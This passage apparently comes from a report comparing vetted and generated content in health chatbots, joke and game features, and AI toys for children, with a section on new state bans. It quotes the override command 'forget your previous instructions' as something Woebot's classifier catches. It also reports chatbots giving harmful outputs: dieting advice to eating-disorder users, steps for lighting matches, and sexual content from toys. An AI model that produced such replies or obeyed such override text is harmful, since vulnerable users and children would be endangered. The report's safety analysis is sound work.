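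Both versions offered the same few activities. Woebot asked how the user felt, summarised the problem and asked whether the summary was right. It then guided the user in challenging negative thoughts or, if the user was in a good mood, listing things to be grateful for.

| | Generative version | Rules-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (maximum 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with Woebot after two weeks (maximum 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
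| Problems summarised accurately, according to the user | 98% | 69% |
| Average number of sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Average number of messages exchanged | 267 | 342 |

The generative version was much better at the one task that depended on what the user had just typed, yet its users were no more satisfied. Campellone and colleagues suggest that it was more efficient because it understood people in fewer messages. But people could equally have sent fewer messages because they were less interested in it.

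Users also seem to have had trouble telling the versions apart. In the generative group, 66% correctly guessed which version they had, compared with 34% in the rules-based group. If everyone had to choose one or the other, about two thirds of each group thought they were talking to the generative version.

The company put several layers of checks around the models. A classifier examined everything users typed for signs that they intended to harm themselves or someone else, or had recently done so. If it flagged a message, the software withheld it from the language model and offered the user a list of helplines. Another classifier caught gibberish, unrelated questions and commands such as "forget your previous instructions". The company also instructed the model not to diagnose, give medical advice or use offensive language. Microsoft, which hosted the models, supplied a filter for harmful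 content, and ordinary code checked each reply for correct format and banned words.

After the trial, members of the study team read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave medical advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. They found four odd replies. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had typed in Spanish. The fourth told someone who had said only that they were "hungover" that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories". It broke none of the four rules, but would be a bad reply to somebody with a drinking problem.

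These results are encouraging, but they don't show that such a chatbot is safe for the public. All the authors worked for Woebot Health, and the trial was too small to detect modest differences between the groups. It excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had a plan to. Even so, the classifier flagged at least one message from about a fifth of the participants, and the published results don't include the number of worrying messages it missed. By the rule of three, 2,207 clean replies show only that the failure rate is probably below about one in 740. That estimate assumes the replies were independent, but they were not, because they came from 81 people's conversations. The main model, text-davinci-003, is also very old, and a current one would probably write better replies.

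The trial did not measure whether anyone's mental health improved. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) reviews 14 studies that did measure symptoms. In an early trial with 70 students, Woebot reduced depression by 0.44 standard deviations relative to a control group. Therabot, a generative chatbot tested on 210 adults, reduced it by about 0.85, but a programme of therapy exercises sent by text message reduced it by about 0.76. The studies had different participants, lengths and control groups, so these figures cannot establish that generation works better, but they do suggest that a simple format can help people a good deal.

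### What happened to Tessa

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Psychologists wrote its dialogue around body-image exercises. In a trial of 700 at-risk women, those who used it became less preoccupied with their weight and shape. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered Tessa on its website, and the company Cass ran the software.

In May 2023, shortly before the charity was due to close its human helpline, an activist named Sharon Maxwell tried Tessa and posted its replies. The replies included advice to lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day, and to weigh herself regularly. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The charity took Tessa down on 30 May.

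Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that the company had upgraded the system in 2022 with an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI. He said the charity's contract covered the change. The charity's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said nobody had told the charity about the change, which it would never have approved.

If Rauws's account is right, the public was using a different product from the one the psychologists had tested. A team that buys a vetted chatbot therefore needs a contract that forbids the vendor from adding a new way of producing answers without the team's approval, and it should test the whole product again after every change.

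A general filter for harmful content might well have passed Tessa's advice, because many doctors give the same advice to patients who need to lose weight. For the same reason, an ordinary approved leaflet on healthy eating would not have solved the charity's problem. Somebody had to check the answers with this group of users in mind. The generative Woebot had a much narrower job than a feature that answers open questions, so we can infer little from its clean record about how Tessa's new feature should have performed.

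### How often chatbots get medical questions wrong

Early voice assistants were unreliable sources of medical advice. In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (2018), Bickmore and colleagues had 54 people ask Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant about medical situations and report what they would do next. They reached a decision in only 168 of 394 attempts. Acting on 49 of those decisions could have caused harm, including 27 that could have led to a death.

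Chatbots now answer nearly everything, and a great many people ask them. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, cites OpenAI's figure of more than 230 million people a week using ChatGPT for health and wellness. Measured error rates vary enormously:

- Draelos and colleagues gave patients' questions to four chatbots. According to *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, between 21.6% and 43.2% of the answers were problematic, depending on the chatbot, and between 5% and 13% were unsafe. The editorial describes what seems to be the same study, in which one answer recommended giving water to infants.
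- Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reports a test of five chatbots in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic".
- *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* found no harmful advice in 100 answers from five chatbots, including one running GPT-5.5, though two of the chatbots left out more key information than the others.

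The choice of questions probably explains much of this variation. Standard questions about one cancer have well-known answers in the guidelines, whereas a worried parent's question may leave out the baby's age. Raters also differ in how strictly they mark, and some tests used models that are now old. A product team can't take any of these figures as the error rate for its own feature.

A new model will not necessarily be better on every question. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals tried to find faults in several versions of ChatGPT. Of the prompts that GPT-3.5 answered appropriately, 21.5% got inappropriate answers from later models.

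Expert answers are not always more accurate than chatbot answers. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* compared the two on questions about weight-loss surgery. Raters considered 17.3% of the experts' answers incorrect, including 9.8% that were potentially harmful or misleading. For the chatbots, the figures were 5.4% and about 2.7%, and raters considered none of the answers from ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4 incorrect. These results suggest that a team should have a second person check each answer, even when a specialist wrote it.

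Users do little of this checking themselves. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 63 chatbot users. Of these, 48% had followed a chatbot's health advice and only 19% had compared it with another source. Checking can also be hard. In the rosacea study, 18% to 50% of the references ChatGPT-5.2 supplied did not exist.

### When members of the public do the asking

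A model that can answer a question correctly can still fail to help the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

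When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models' answers included a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, which was significantly worse than the control group. They were also no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, people left important details out of their first message. The models often mentioned a relevant condition, but they listed it among several others, and people had trouble picking it out.

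Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and GPT-4o told one of them to seek emergency care. The other had called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested a migraine and rest in a dark, quiet room, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

A vetted answer about headaches would have served both people well if it began with the warning signs, such as a severe headache that comes on suddenly. Neither would have needed to know that the suddenness was worth mentioning. But a fixed answer cannot ask follow-up questions, and a better chatbot could. *SymptomAI* (Breda and Sunshine, 2026) describes a national study of a Google agent for assessing symptoms, and notes that an interview alone is enough for a large share of diagnoses. The models that Bean and colleagues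 tested are old, and current ones may be much better at asking follow-up questions.

More recent products have made serious errors even when given complete information. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, partly to advise people on how urgently they needed care. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 60 case descriptions and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to produce 960 tests. In 52% of the clear emergencies, the product recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

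That figure overstates the problem, because it covers only two conditions, and a severe asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 further tests with strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies. But the asthma replies are worrying, because they identified the patient's rising carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A vetted answer could include advice to call an ambulance if a reliever inhaler isn't working.

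Some models instead treat cases as more urgent than they are. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-5 recognised all 28 psychiatric emergencies in one set of tests, but it put only 45.5% of all 112 cases in the right category and tended to overestimate their urgency. Overestimating urgency is safer than underestimating it, but the needless visits take up doctors' time.

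### Doctors who edit generated answers

A team might instead have a model write each answer and a doctor correct it. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Editing with AI*, with nine eye surgeons in India and 144 common questions about cataract surgery. The surgeons answered some questions from scratch. For others, they edited a GPT-4o draft or typed instructions for the model to revise it. Other surgeons in the group then rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them.

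| | Written from scratch | Draft edited by hand | Draft changed through instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Share of drafts that the surgeon changed | – | 24% | 35% |

The answers that surgeons wrote alone were the shortest and were most often rated harmful. One patient asked about complete rest after surgery, and the surgeon said to resume daily activities without mentioning any restrictions. A busy surgeon typing two lines can easily forget something that a model would include.

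The surgeons caught real errors. One draft said that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye during the operation, which was false. Another told patients to fast for six hours beforehand when two hours was enough. However, the surgeons left most drafts unchanged. One surgeon said he would normally tell patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he kept the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong". The study did not rate the unedited drafts separately, so it can't show how much the editing improved safety.

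The surgeons also disagreed about whether all patients should get the same answer. One said he would give different advice on swimming to a city patient who uses a pool and a rural patient who swims in a well. Another thought a hospital should want all its surgeons to give the same date for the first check-up. For a widely used feature, a team could have one doctor edit each common answer once and a second doctor check it, then reuse the answer. That would cost far less than editing a reply to every patient, and the doctors could spend much longer than 28 seconds on each answer.

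### Content from the NHS and Harvard

Technology companies have also obtained health content from established medical publishers. In July 2019 the British government announced that Alexa would answer questions such as "How do I treat a migraine?" with information from the NHS website. The government hoped this would help people who have difficulty using the web, including some blind people. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had agreed to pay to use articles from Harvard Health Publishing, part of Harvard Medical School, in its Copilot assistant.

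Both arrangements are forms of vetted-source retrieval, and as with Google's summaries, good sources do not by themselves make the answers faithful.

A German chatbot for Parkinson's disease gives a better idea of what can go wrong in practice. In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026) studied jAImes, which a patients' foundation made freely available in November 2025. One model wrote answers from 221 approved documents, and another put them into plain language. The system was told not to diagnose patients or recommend changes to their treatment. The researchers examined all 2,035 conversations from 129 days of use. The research team included the system's developer and the foundation's president, but only clinicians with no ties to either organisation judged the critical errors.

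Software rated 88.6% of the conversations as good. Clinicians reviewed 45 that had raised some concern and confirmed a critical failure in five. They then read a random 100 of the "good" conversations and found critical errors in four. If that sample is typical, about 70 of the 1,803 "good" conversations contained such an error, though the true number could plausibly be from about 30 to 180. The confirmed failures included an inappropriate recommendation of memantine, a dementia drug, for dementia in Parkinson's disease.

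This is a high rate for a medical product whose documents were all approved. It also means a team can't rely on software alone to find its mistakes. Even a small charity could afford to read a hundred random conversations a month.

### What a fixed answer leaves out

The best argument against vetted answers is that they don't account for the individual patient's circumstances. An approved page can correctly state that paracetamol and ibuprofen have no harmful interaction, but a reader with a stomach ulcer who then takes ibuprofen may be harmed. Critics made a similar complaint about Google's liver-test summaries, some of which the company later removed.

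In *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, Google researchers Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much personal information improves AI answers to health questions. They matched 2,257 questions with anonymised medical records and had Gemini 3.0 Flash answer each one with no record, a basic summary of the patient or the full clinical notes. Clinicians who could see the records rated the helpfulness of the answers to 95 of the questions on a scale from −1 to 1. The answers scored 0.13 with no record, 0.53 with the summary and 0.49 with the full notes.

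In one case, a woman whose record showed a persistently fast heartbeat, weight loss and fatigue asked what a fast heartbeat meant. The general answer listed possible causes, while the answer that used her record suggested the heartbeat might be a clue to her other symptoms. Without the records, the model also missed warning signs such as blood loss. An approved article would have had the same gaps as the model's general answers.

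But the clinicians found no significant difference in safety or accuracy, and some remarked that the general answers were unlikely to hurt anyone. Personal data also introduced errors. With the full notes, about 6% of answers confused the order of events, for example by treating a discontinued medicine as current. With only the summary, the model invented results for a mammogram a patient asked about. When another patient asked about red skin, it considered only conditions already in the record, which the clinicians thought could be harmful. *ChatGPT, Claude Clash With Doctors Over Apple Health Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT and Claude graded a person's heart health from years of Apple Watch data, and doctors said the grades did not hold up.

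*The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, *Nature*, October 2026) describes a Google prototype for personalised health advice. It has separate agents for analysing data, supplying medical knowledge and coaching, and another component that decides which of them should handle each request. The medical agent wrote health summaries for 30 people from their blood tests, questionnaires and fitness trackers. Clinicians rated 65% of its summaries useful or very useful, compared with 30% of those from the underlying model alone.

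A safety review found no or minimal potential for harm in 83% of the summaries, potential for mild harm in 15%, and potential for moderate to severe harm in 2%. At those rates, about 20,000 in a million summaries could cause moderate to severe harm. The prototype used Gemini 2.0, and a newer model might do much better, but it would have to improve a great deal to be acceptable at that volume. Experts also saw much larger differences between the full system and simpler ones than ordinary users did, so user ratings are a poor test of health advice.

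Heydari and colleagues recommend that future versions retrieve health information only from selected sources, such as the World Health Organization, and either refuse high-risk questions or hand them to a clinician. They also point out that many people turn to AI because they cannot see a clinician soon, so only telling them to see one may not help.

A vetted feature can also tailor its answers somewhat to the patient. In Sayres and colleagues' study, clinicians found a short summary of age, sex, conditions and medicines at least as useful as the full notes. Before answering the painkiller question, an assistant could ask whether the person has had a stomach ulcer, takes blood thinners or is pregnant, and then choose an approved answer. Three yes-or-no questions produce at most eight versions, which a pharmacist could check in an afternoon. Ten questions would produce up to 1,024, which makes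 generating the answer much more attractive.

### Crisis-line messages

Fixed wording makes most sense when someone mentions suicide, because the essential information is short and nearly the same for everyone in a country. Models often leave out part of it when they write the reply. *Large language models for late-life depression* tested three chatbots on 30 crisis cases each. ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 40% of cases, Gemini in 27% and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in 13%. An approved message would include every element each time, provided someone checks that the helpline number still works.

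A vetted crisis message also has to appear when it is needed. ChatGPT Health has a banner headed "Help is available" that links to the American crisis line 988. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with 14 descriptions of patients who had suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four. One patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 tests of that description, but in none of the 16 that also included his normal blood-test results, which are no reason to withhold a crisis line. The test required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency, so it may behave differently in ordinary conversation.

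The Parkinson's chatbot failed in the same way. When one user wrote explicitly about suicide, the emergency response its developers had prepared did not start. Nobody was monitoring the conversations live, and nobody could contact the user afterwards because the service was anonymous. The foundation strengthened the crisis instructions after the review found the conversation.

A team can reduce such misses by setting a low threshold for the crisis message and showing it alongside the normal reply. Someone who didn't need it then loses only a moment and still gets an answer. Woebot's classifier kept flagged messages from reaching the model, which prevents a bad generated reply but can end a conversation that a distressed person wanted to continue.

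## Which jokes, games and challenges can be generated, and what changes for children?

Jokes, quizzes and physical challenges differ mainly in what happens when an answer is bad. The requests otherwise look similar, because people make them for fun, the answers are short, and an editor could approve a hundred of each fairly quickly.

A bad joke usually does no more than bore or offend the listener. A quiz can teach something false or mark a correct answer wrong. A challenge tells someone to do something physical, often straight away, so it can cause harm before anyone can correct it. A child who doesn't understand electricity has no reason to doubt an instruction like the one Alexa read out about the outlet.

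The earlier cost comparison used invented figures in which each bad answer did $100,000 of harm and vetting avoided 9 cents of expected harm per request. If a bad joke costs the company only $50 in goodwill, vetting avoids the same 9 cents only if the model's jokes would offend about one more listener in every 550 than the vetted jokes do. A racist joke that reaches the newspapers would cost far more than $50, but most bad jokes are merely unfunny.

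Users also lose less when a team restricts challenges than when it restricts jokes. People ask for jokes about their own hobbies and friends, which no collection can cover, but a few hundred indoor challenges would keep most children busy for a long time. The case for an allowlist is therefore strongest for challenges. A model can still choose an approved challenge that suits the weather and the objects a child has at hand, provided the software then reads out the stored text.

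### Are generated jokes any good?

Early generated jokes were less varied than a modest written collection. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, asked ChatGPT for a joke 1,008 times, and more than 90% of the replies were the same 25 jokes. One was about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field. Most were old jokes, so ChatGPT was in effect repeating a very small collection that nobody had chosen.

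*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) traces this kind of repetition partly to the human ratings used in training, because raters tend to prefer familiar text. It proposes asking the model for several answers, each with a probability. This made creative writing, including jokes, 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. A product can also record which jokes each user has heard and tell the model to avoid them.

*One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (Wu, Weber and Müller, 2025) compared captions for popular meme images written by people alone, by people working with a language model, and by the model alone. Raters found the model's captions funnier on average, but people wrote the funniest ones.

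That average makes the model look better than it should in a comparison with Alexa's joke writers, who threw out the jokes that nobody laughed at. A team can do the same with generated jokes by having a model write a thousand and keeping the best hundred. This produces vetted content with much less work than a writers' room needs, but it still can't provide jokes tailored to a user, such as one about their cat.

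There is less evidence on offensiveness. Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni (2025), in *Humor as a window into generative AI bias*, had ChatGPT make pictures "funnier". The new versions showed more people who were old, heavy or visually impaired, but fewer women and fewer members of racial minorities. Training seems to have made the model careful about some groups and not others. The study used pictures and an older model, so it can't give an error rate for jokes today, but it suggests that a team should test for mockery of groups its filters may overlook.

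Generation now seems the better choice when an adult asks for a joke about a particular subject. A large vetted collection works nearly as well on a speaker in a child's bedroom, because young children are often happy to hear the same joke again.

### Games with rules and games with characters

Some games need no generation. A spelling game needs only a list of words that someone has checked once, because correct spellings almost never change. In November 2026 NBC News tested B.B. Hue, a toy rabbit that Fitkol sold as an educational tool. According to TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026), the toy misspelled "apple", "playground" and "sunshine".

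Games with rules pose a different problem. When a language model plays twenty questions, it may not have chosen a secret word. It can give a plausible answer to each question and then reveal a word that contradicts some of its answers. Ordinary software can prevent this by choosing a word from a list, storing it and giving it to the model at every turn. As with the medical calculators, a tested program applies the rules and keeps score, while the model generates the conversation.

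A generated narrator is most useful in a story that the player can take in any direction. If a player tries to bribe a dragon with a sandwich, a prewritten game probably has no reply, but a model can write one. The same freedom lets players get characters to say things the developer didn't intend. In May 2025 Epic Games added a Darth Vader with generated speech to *Fortnite*, and players quickly got him to swear. In one widely shared clip, he repeated a streamer's swear words while scolding her for using them. Epic said it had released a fix within 30 minutes.

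A scripted Vader could not have repeated a player's words, but he would have been much duller. Generation was a defensible choice for that game because the harm was slight and Epic was watching closely. It would be harder to defend if the narrator told players to do things in their own homes. Once a story tells a child to fetch something sharp from the kitchen, the software should treat the game as a challenge.

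### PIRG's tests of AI toys

Young children can make all these requests to toys with built-in chatbots, often with no adult listening. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, has tested such toys for two years. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four and fully tested three, because the fourth could not stay connected to the internet. The three were Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio that is unrelated to the chatbot of the same name; Miko 3, a small robot with a screen; and Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy.

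The researchers asked where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They also asked about sex, drugs and violence, both early in conversations and in longer ones lasting ten minutes to an hour. They set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting.

| | Grok | Miko 3 | Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous objects it helped to find | Plastic bags | Plastic bags, matches | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags |
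| Sex, drugs and violence, early on | Usually changed the subject | Usually suggested asking a grown-up | Gave some information, then changed the subject |
| The same subjects in long conversations | Kept to its limits | Could not hold a long conversation | Became sexually explicit |

Only Kumma got worse as conversations went on. It took up a sexual topic that a researcher had mentioned, described it in growing detail and introduced new ones. With a different language model selected, it also explained step by step how to light a match. It warned never to play with matches alone only after giving the steps, when a child following them would already have lit the match.

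Miko 3 seems to have behaved well partly because it did not remember what users had told it. When a researcher said that his favourite colour was blue and then asked what his favourite colour was, it could not answer. In its normal mode it handled each question separately, so nobody could lead it gradually towards a forbidden subject. But it sometimes misheard "Hey Miko, dance" as "CS GO Dance" and described a dance move in *Counter-Strike*, a shooting game for players aged 17 and over.

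The testers were adults looking for faults, and Murray and colleagues thought a child was unlikely to ask the sexual questions in the same way. The toys also answered the same question differently at different times, so the table shows what they can do but not how often they do it.

PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous things. Their filters became less reliable as conversations continued. The panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Alilo marketed its bunny for children as young as three. The bunny had also failed a PIRG test the year before, after which the company promised a rigorous review. *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York*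 (Giella, 2026) adds that a toy yeti from ebloma also gave dangerous and mature answers.

PIRG had already tested at least four of the seven toys in 2025. One of them, FoloToy's Kumma bear, improved a great deal. FoloToy suspended sales after the 2025 tests, and a year later the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even when they were long. Grok and Miko 3 still had fairly strong safeguards, and the Alilo bunny failed again. A company can therefore fix a bad toy, but the box won't tell parents whether it has.

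Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that reviews children's media, judged 27% of the AI toy outputs in its tests unsuitable for children, although every toy had some protection on sensitive subjects. The rate in ordinary play would be much lower. If all the test questions were on sensitive subjects, a child who has a hundred exchanges a day and raises such a subject once in every thousand would get an unsuitable answer about every five weeks. At that rate, even a toy with few owners would be a high-exposure feature.

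Most of the toy companies had not built their own models. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default in 2025, although OpenAI did not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT. OpenAI told PIRG that its rules require other companies to keep minors safe and that it gives them tools to detect harmful content. Murray and colleagues could not establish whether the toy companies had to use those tools, or whether they used them at all. A small toy company may therefore be responsible for the hardest part of keeping children safe, with few people to do it.

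### What the shops did

Retailers withdrew toys within weeks of the 2026 tests. TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Amazon, Target, Walmart and Macy's stopped selling the Contixo Pixie Paw, a plush cat that had described firing squads and massacres to NBC News. Contixo marketed it for children as young as three. Amazon and Walmart also dropped the panda and the bunny, and Macy's dropped the bunny.

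Macy's said it had received no customer complaints about the toys. A team that relies on complaints may miss bad answers, because a three-year-old will not complain to the shop and may not realise that anything is wrong.

Amazon then went further and removed most AI toys. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) lists eight affected brands, counted by the children's advocacy group Fairplay. Fairplay and more than 150 other organisations and experts had asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling such toys. According to Fairplay, a few remained on Amazon's site, and eBay had not acted similarly by early December.

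Amazon now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys on its site, as it does for life jackets and fire extinguishers. TechSpot reports that an approved toy must filter what it says, give parents some control over it, and let them see and erase the data it holds about their child. Walmart told Giella that it blocks AI-powered and internet-connected children's toys that do not meet its certification requirements.

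Amazon's rule creates an allowlist of toys, but not of answers. An approved bear can still generate a sentence that nobody has read, and its maker can switch to another language model after approval without changing anything in the box. PIRG found that FoloToy had become less open about which model Kumma uses, even as the bear's behaviour improved. Approval would mean more if it applied to a particular version of the software and lapsed when the model changed. (Voice-app stores have a similar difficulty.)

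The removals were also blunt, since they included toys from Miko and Curio, which had some of the better safeguards in PIRG's tests. This was reasonable as a temporary measure because Amazon had no approved list to fall back on. But if the removals last, companies will have less reason to improve their safeguards.

### Structured content instead of open chat

A company can remove open-ended chat for young people and still offer them a product. Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025. It gave them Stories instead, in which the user picks characters, a genre and a premise, then makes choices as the plot unfolds.

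A model still writes the text in Stories, so the text is not vetted. The safety comes from limiting what the user can do. A user choosing between two doors has fewer ways to steer the model towards a forbidden subject over an hour, and the characters act out a plot instead of discussing the user's life. Those limits address two of the faults PIRG found in toys, but the model could still write something unsuitable unprompted.

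For younger children, a team could have people check every passage of such a story. A story with three choices at each of five points has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 passages, including the opening. A model could write them all in advance, and an editor who spent a minute on each would finish in about six hours. There would be far fewer to read if some branches rejoined, as they usually do in printed adventure books. The story would still respond to the child's choices, but she could not add details of her own, such as her dog.

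A toy can also mix structured and open content. Miko 3 comes with many games and lessons that do not use its chatbot, and by 2026 parents could turn the chatbot off.

### Where California and New York draw the line

Both states have passed temporary bans on some AI toys, and neither ban mentions whether anyone has checked the toy's replies.

California's ban depends on a definition from an earlier law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs, including by having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The law makes several exceptions, two of which matter for entertainment:

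- A bot inside a video game is exempt if it is limited to replies about the game. It must be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to keep up a conversation on other unrelated topics.
- A stand-alone speaker that acts as a voice assistant is exempt if it does not sustain a relationship across interactions or produce outputs "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user".

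The game exception favors narrow design, but it applies only to games with a screen, so a quiz inside a plush bear would not qualify. The speaker exception fits the old Alexa fairly well, but it is a weaker fit for a generative assistant with a memory and a sassy personality. A strict reader could also object that jokes are meant to elicit an emotional response.

The 2025 law let companies offer companion chatbots under certain conditions, such as having a procedure for users who mention suicide. The new law, whose text is in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), prohibits making or selling any toy that includes a companion chatbot. It defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. The ban starts on 1 January 2027 and ends on 1 January 2031. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

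Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's ban on 24 November 2026. It takes effect on 22 February 2027, lasts five years and covers toys for children aged 12 and under. The bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets the attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that anyone was hurt. It bans toys that contain an "AI companion", a term that the state had already defined. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), such a system simulates a sustained human-like relationship by doing three things:

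1. It remembers earlier interactions and the user's preferences, and uses them to personalise the conversation.
2. It asks emotional questions that the user did not prompt.
3. It keeps up a continuing dialogue about personal matters.

The word "and" joins the items, so a system apparently has to do all three. The governor's office described the ban more broadly, as covering toys that use the internet to hold conversations with children.

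### Three kinds of toy under the bans

Suppose one toy plays recorded stories, a second picks from replies that people have approved, and a third generates whatever it says. The second and third could each be built with or without memory of the child. Neither ban is in force yet, so no court has ruled on the interpretations below.

| Toy | Have people checked its words? | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
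| Plays recorded stories at the press of a button | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Picks approved quiz replies and forgets the child | Yes | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Picks approved replies, remembers the child and asks about her feelings | Yes | Probably banned | Probably banned |
| Generates stories and forgets the child after each one | No | Unclear | Probably allowed |
| Generates conversation, remembers the child and asks about her feelings | No | Banned | Banned |

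The recorded-story toy is the easy case because it does not adapt to the child or form a relationship with her. The bans would not apply to it even if one of its stories described the penny stunt, though other safety laws might.

Mattel's Hello Barbie, from 2015, was much like the toy in the third row. It sent a recording of the child's voice to a server, which chose the most suitable of thousands of prewritten lines. The doll could bring up details from a conversation weeks later. Although people had written every line, the replies adapted to the child and the doll kept up something like a friendship. A manufacturer would have difficulty arguing in New York that choosing a stored line isn't AI, because the state's definition includes systems that make "recommendations, or decisions".

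The story generator in the fourth row is the opposite case. Nobody has read its stories, yet it lacks the memory that New York's definition requires. California's text is less clear. "Multiple interactions" might mean several exchanges in one afternoon, and "including" leaves some doubt about whether every listed feature is necessary.

The laws make more sense as a response to a different worry, that children will become emotionally attached to the product. When a PIRG researcher asked Miko 3 in 2025 how it would feel if he left, it replied that it would feel "very sad". A writer could have scripted that line and an editor could have approved it, because nothing in it is false, rude or dangerous in the usual sense. Sesame Workshop, which makes *Sesame Street*, has ruled out an AI-powered Elmo because it might compete with the bond between a child and an adult, an objection that checking each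 reply for knives and swearing would not address.

A children's feature therefore needs both safe replies and a design that does not make the child feel responsible for a machine. An editor can help prevent that feeling by rejecting any line that discourages the child from leaving, but the toy's designers decide whether it has a memory.

### Do the bans catch educational toys?

Neither law has an exception for education. A robot that remembers which words a child finds hard, encourages her when she is frustrated and asks about her day could be a good language tutor and still meet both definitions. Murray and colleagues, who are critical of AI toys, cite a study in which an AI chatbot improved primary-school pupils' results in English as a foreign language. They also mention early research with college students on fitting lessons to the learner. A ban of four or five years might delay such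 products, and companies could lose interest in making them.

Miko, which describes its product as an educational robot with safety at its core, told Giella that the robot does better than leading general-purpose models on the company's own child-safety tests. It also pointed out that PIRG had found the robot's safeguards the most consistent. A parent could reasonably ask why the state should forbid both a toy that did well in testing and one that listed places to find knives.

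R.J. Cross, who leads PIRG's work on AI toys, accepts part of this argument. She told Giella there could be room for toys that are really educational tools, but the current ones are general-purpose chatbots designed to be a child's friend. She sees the bans as a pause for companies and regulators to work out what role AI should have.

The definitions leave educational companies more room than the word "ban" suggests. A tutoring product can teach spelling from a checked list and choose each exercise based on the child's last answer, without ever asking how she feels. That would probably be enough to comply in New York. In California, leaving the companion chatbot out of the toy would be safer, because the law covers any toy that "includes" one and doesn't address whether it can be switched off. Products that teach through long, personal conversations would lose the most, and there is still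 little evidence that such conversations teach young children better than a well-made game.

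## Does reviewing voice apps before release keep bad content out?

Amazon's new approval scheme for AI toys resembles the one it has run for years for Alexa's third-party apps, which it calls skills. Developers have written tens of thousands of skills, including quizzes, stories, joke collections and fact services. Google ran a similar store for its Assistant's apps, which it called actions. Both companies reviewed apps before release, but researchers found that many rule-breaking apps got through. Even a careful review could not have covered everything an approved app might say later.

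### What Amazon and Google reviewed

A developer submitting an Alexa app gives Amazon a name, a description and sample phrases for each intent, and states on a form whether the app collects personal information and whether it targets children under 13. The program that produces the replies stays on a server the developer controls. When a user speaks, Amazon works out the intent and sends it to that server, and Alexa reads out whatever the server returns.

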